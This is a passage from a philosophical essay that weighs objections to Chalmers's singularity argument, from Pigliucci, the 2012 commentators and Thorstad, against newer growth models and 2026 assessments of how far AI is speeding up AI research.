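Chalmers's argument for a singularity doesn't depend on whether an upload would be conscious or the same person as the original. An upload that was neither could still do AI research.

### What computers have done since

Pigliucci came close to conceding the point about performance in 2013. He wrote in *Philosophy not in the business of producing theories* that a computer would eventually pass Turing's test, in which a machine tries to convince a human judge that it is human. He thought this would show only that a computer can simulate a person's external behaviour. But Chalmers's argument requires only behaviour, provided that this behaviour includes designing AI as well as holding a conversation.

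In the same essay Pigliucci defended Searle's "Chinese room" argument. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese answering written questions in Chinese by looking up the symbols in a rule book. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but the man is only manipulating symbols. Pigliucci agreed with Searle that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding, and he took the failures of AI since 1980 as strong evidence for this. For example, questions that required a subtle grasp of human culture could stump Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer. But the room answers every question perfectly, so Searle's argument doesn't imply that computers will get things wrong, and neither Watson's mistakes nor the better answers of later computers are evidence for or against it.

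Pigliucci's 2009 explanation is easier to test. If AI had stalled because intelligence isn't algorithmic, we would expect programs to keep failing outside narrow tasks like chess, but a single language model can now write working software, translate between languages and answer questions about law or medicine. People can argue about whether that makes it AI in Chalmers's sense, but it comes much closer than a chess program to passing Yudkowsky's test of intelligence.

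Computers have also made progress in mathematics, where Penrose thought human insight went beyond any algorithm. As early as July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. That score would have earned a human contestant a silver medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in the formal language Lean, so that software could check every step. The result shows that a program can find proofs that demand ingenuity from people, though it doesn't refute Penrose's claim that people can see truths no algorithm could ever prove.

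Pigliucci could still say that human intelligence isn't algorithmic "in the same sense" as the programs of 2009. Today's models learn most of their abilities from training rather than from rules written by programmers. But they run on digital computers, so their abilities don't depend on whatever is special about the brain.

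## How do his objections compare with those of other critics?

Later critics had an advantage over Pigliucci because they could read the finished paper. In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* ran a symposium of 26 commentaries on it. The contributors included nine philosophers and eight AI researchers, but not Pigliucci. In a single reply to them all, Chalmers estimated that about four commentaries endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, eleven or so were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven were wholly sceptical. The journal had invited the contributors, so his count was not a poll of expert opinion.

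By Chalmers's account, only three of the seven full sceptics engaged his arguments in detail: the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, the AI researcher Drew McDermott and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky. Plotnitsky thought that brains and evolution might be too complex to reproduce, and Chalmers answered that this was why he had allowed centuries.

Ned Block raised another objection at a seminar on Chalmers's paper, which Brown described in *The Singularity, Again*. Brown thought Chalmers answered it well but did not report the answer, so the reply given here comes from the paper.

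| Critic | Objection | Target | Chalmers's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Susan Greenfield, neuroscientist | Intelligence takes understanding as well as information-processing | The premise that there will be AI | The argument still works if "intelligence" means understanding |
| Francis Heylighen, cyberneticist | Intelligence takes a body in an environment | The premise that there will be AI | Engineers can build a robot body, or simulate the surroundings too |
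| Selmer Bringsjord | Ordinary computers can't match people, or create anything that exceeds ordinary computation | The premise that there will be AI, and the later steps | Ordinary computation leaves plenty of room above the human level |
| Drew McDermott | Ever smaller gains converge on a limit | The step from AI+ to AI++ | The argument stipulates a minimum gain, so a critic must show that machines can't keep achieving it |
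| Jesse Prinz, philosopher | Humanity will probably die out first | No premise, since extinction is a defeater | The conclusion holds only absent defeaters |
| Daniel Dennett, philosopher | Any measure of intelligence that people devise will be human-centred | The measure of intelligence | Such a measure would still capture something people care about |
| Ned Block | Human intelligence may be a "bag of tricks" that won't explode | The step from AI+ to AI++ | One self-amplifying capacity is enough, if other capacities rise with it |

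### Pigliucci's closest allies

Pigliucci's objections are most like Greenfield's. Both doubt that processing information is enough for intelligence, and neither says much about the step from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers replies to Greenfield that we can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout his argument. A brain emulation would understand as much as a person, people could extend the technology to build systems that understand more, and those systems could create others that understand still more.

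This reply doesn't answer Pigliucci, who agreed with Searle that manipulating symbols isn't enough for understanding and could deny that the emulation understands anything. To answer him, Chalmers has to rely on measuring intelligence by behaviour.

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued, as Pigliucci had, that existing AI was nowhere near human intelligence. Chalmers replied that this casts doubt on forecasts of human-level AI within years, and perhaps decades, but not within centuries. The same reply works against Pigliucci's evidence from slow progress. Aleksander also thought that people would need a complete psychology of themselves before they could design anything more intelligent. Chalmers disagreed because machine learning and artificial evolution might produce intelligence in another way. Engineers trained language models without such a psychology, which supports Chalmers's view.

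Dennett's objection resembles Pigliucci's complaint about definitions, but Dennett expects the measure of intelligence to be biased, while Pigliucci doubts that a usable one exists. Chalmers's reply to Dennett assumes that people can devise a measure, so it does not answer Pigliucci's doubt. Block's objection is closer to Pigliucci's dislike of G, and Block improves on it by giving a reason. If human intelligence is a collection of separate skills, a machine could get much better at one without getting better at the rest. Block therefore doubts that the other skills would improve too, as Chalmers's argument from G requires.

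Bringsjord has a more technical version of Pigliucci's suspicion that intelligence isn't algorithmic. He holds that people can do things no Turing machine can, and that a Turing machine can't create a system with such powers. Chalmers points out that greater intelligence doesn't require them. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could differ enormously in intelligence without doing anything a Turing machine couldn't do, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think Einstein was near the top of that range.

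Prinz disputes Chalmers's forecast but not his premises. At the seminar he listed ways humanity might end before a singularity, including an alien attack, a pandemic and a depressed teenager with a miniature nuclear weapon. In his commentary he adds that we probably live in a simulation, and that its creators would destroy us before we built anything that could threaten them. Chalmers replies that the creators would probably run millions of simulations without watching most of them, and would have little to fear from the ones they didn't watch. Prinz could still be right about extinction, and Pigliucci's title would then be true, though Pigliucci never gave that reason for it.

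The economist Robin Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter. He said that IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and that cultural development adds to human abilities, so superintelligence would eventually arrive anyway. Chalmers answered that three points a decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years, which might produce AI+ levels of intelligence but not AI++.

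### The objection that Pigliucci missed

None of the commentators concentrated on the proportionality thesis, the claim that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence. Chalmers was mildly disappointed, because he thought his argument might depend largely on it. McDermott came closest when he suggested that the gains might converge, but Pigliucci never raised the issue.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on it. Suppose that human intelligence scores 1, that the first AI+ is 10 per cent more intelligent, and that each machine designs the next. If every generation gains 10 per cent, the score after *n* generations is 1.1 to the power *n*. If the gains halve each time, the score is 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on. The gains could also shrink more slowly, to a half, a third, then a quarter of the original 10 per cent, and so on.

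| Generation | Gains stay at 10% | Gains halve each time | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 | 1.55 |

With constant gains, the machines' intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level in the 49th generation, while with halving gains it levels off about 21 per cent above that level. In the third case, intelligence can grow without limit, but a hundredfold increase takes roughly 60 billion billion generations. So diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion even if there is no upper limit to intelligence.

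The fact that better designers make better designs doesn't settle which case is realistic. Chalmers recounts a parody of Good's argument from a discussion at Berkeley. If we could train a "superteacher" who was better at everything teachers do, including training teachers, the superteacher would train even better ones, causing a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this. A teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the human brain limits how much anyone can learn.

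A defender of Chalmers could say that AI designers don't have to work with the same brain each time. Chalmers argues that they also aren't limited to small improvements, because they may see a promising design that is very different from the current one and leap straight to it. This makes them less likely to get stuck just above the human level, but it doesn't show that the leaps would stay large.

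Chalmers thought that speed and numbers might make up for it if the gains ran out. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Even if it were no cleverer than they were, he said, it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs.

### Thorstad's case against the singularity

In a 2024 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Thorstad makes the argument that the commentators passed over. He grants most of what Pigliucci disputed, namely that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the growth that Chalmers and others expect afterwards.

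Thorstad begins by arguing that very fast growth rarely lasts, so anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence. For example, the world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a regular pace from 1971 to 2014 only because companies spent far more on research as its productivity fell by a factor of 18. He thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problem and not from the people working on it.

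Bottlenecks could also slow the process. If a tenth of a task can't be sped up, the whole task can become at most ten times faster, however fast the rest becomes. Some limits are physical. Chips need energy and expensive factories, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

Thorstad's last reason is that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it depends on how we measure performance. In chess ratings, every 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had already acknowledged that changing the scale can turn one kind of growth into another.

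Thorstad's best objection is to the comparison between Turing and an average person, which Chalmers used to support the proportionality thesis. Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so the comparison isn't evidence about whether returns stay high after many rounds of improvement. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, so the comparison doesn't show that design ability rises with intelligence either.

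This is a good reason to say that Chalmers hasn't established his conclusion. Thorstad goes further and calls the singularity hypothesis improbable, but some of his argument applies less to Chalmers than to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom thought superintelligence would probably emerge within minutes to years of human-level AI, while Chalmers allows decades. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would grow a thousandfold in twenty years, so Chalmers doesn't need accelerating growth.

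### Can growth continue as ideas get harder to find?

Riley Harris summarized Thorstad's paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, and several readers responded to Thorstad in the comments. One argued that standard economic models predict accelerating growth despite strong diminishing returns, if AI can do most human work and people can turn economic output into more AI workers. A defender of the paper answered that it treats diminishing returns as one of five reasons for doubt and never calls them decisive. Another reader objected to the idea of separate bottlenecks because researchers who run short of data, for example, can use computing power to generate more or look for algorithms that need less.

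The point about growth models is the most important, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) explains the mathematics behind it. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the work it does per unit of computing power. Two numbers determine how fast *A* grows. λ (lambda) measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers, who partly duplicate each other's work, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, then doubling *A* also doubles the research workforce. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A* raised to the power λ − β.

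If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, every doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 23 per cent, even though ideas are getting harder to find. With the same λ and a β of 1, every doubling lowers it by 13 per cent. Thorstad's evidence shows that β is greater than zero in many fields, but an explosion is impossible in this model only if β is at least as large as λ.

Ord points out that these models describe an explosion of efficiency or labour, and that nobody has yet modelled an explosion of intelligence. This matters for Chalmers because he stipulates that extra speed doesn't count as extra intelligence. A million copies of a human-level researcher would get a lot done, but they might fail to design a more intelligent researcher.

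### Does AI already speed up AI research?

In 2009 there was almost no evidence about whether AI could help improve AI. The best evidence now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic is one of the leading companies that build them. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, examined internal data on models, computing and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees.

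METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR added in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

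This is good evidence that the feedback Good described partly exists, with people still involved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Lorica limits the same finding to one year. Chalmers's argument depends on what happens over many generations, and high returns now don't guarantee high returns later, so Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example applies here too.

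Progress can also speed up while each generation gains less. Suppose one generation of AI takes twelve months and gains 10 per cent, and the next takes three months and gains 5 per cent. The pace doubles, from about 0.8 to 1.7 per cent a month, even though the gain halves. If each later generation took a quarter of the time and made half the gain, the pace would keep doubling, but after 16 months the machines would level off 21 per cent above where they started. To test the proportionality thesis, we would need to know how much each generation gains as well as how quickly it arrives.

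Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the strength of the feedback. They estimated that a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities requires algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, and that algorithms improve roughly in proportion to research effort. So without extra staff or computing power, each point can lead to the next only if it makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

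They roughly estimated the actual figure at 9 per cent, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. At that level the feedback speeds up progress but can't sustain the acceleration by itself. They thought the figure was rising and might soon pass 15 per cent, though they were very uncertain about both the data and the model.

Any acceleration might be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, and so can only become twice as efficient. They also think the narrow abilities that help with AI research could accelerate without the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. In Chalmers's terms, G could explode without H, which is close to Block's worry about a bag of tricks.

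Computing power could become a bottleneck too, because researchers have to test their ideas in experiments that use a lot of it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether more AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues think attempts to estimate this have been inconclusive, and suggest that AI companies could find out more by randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and computing power.

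All these estimates rely on measures of AI ability, which Pigliucci saw in 2009 as the weak point. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.
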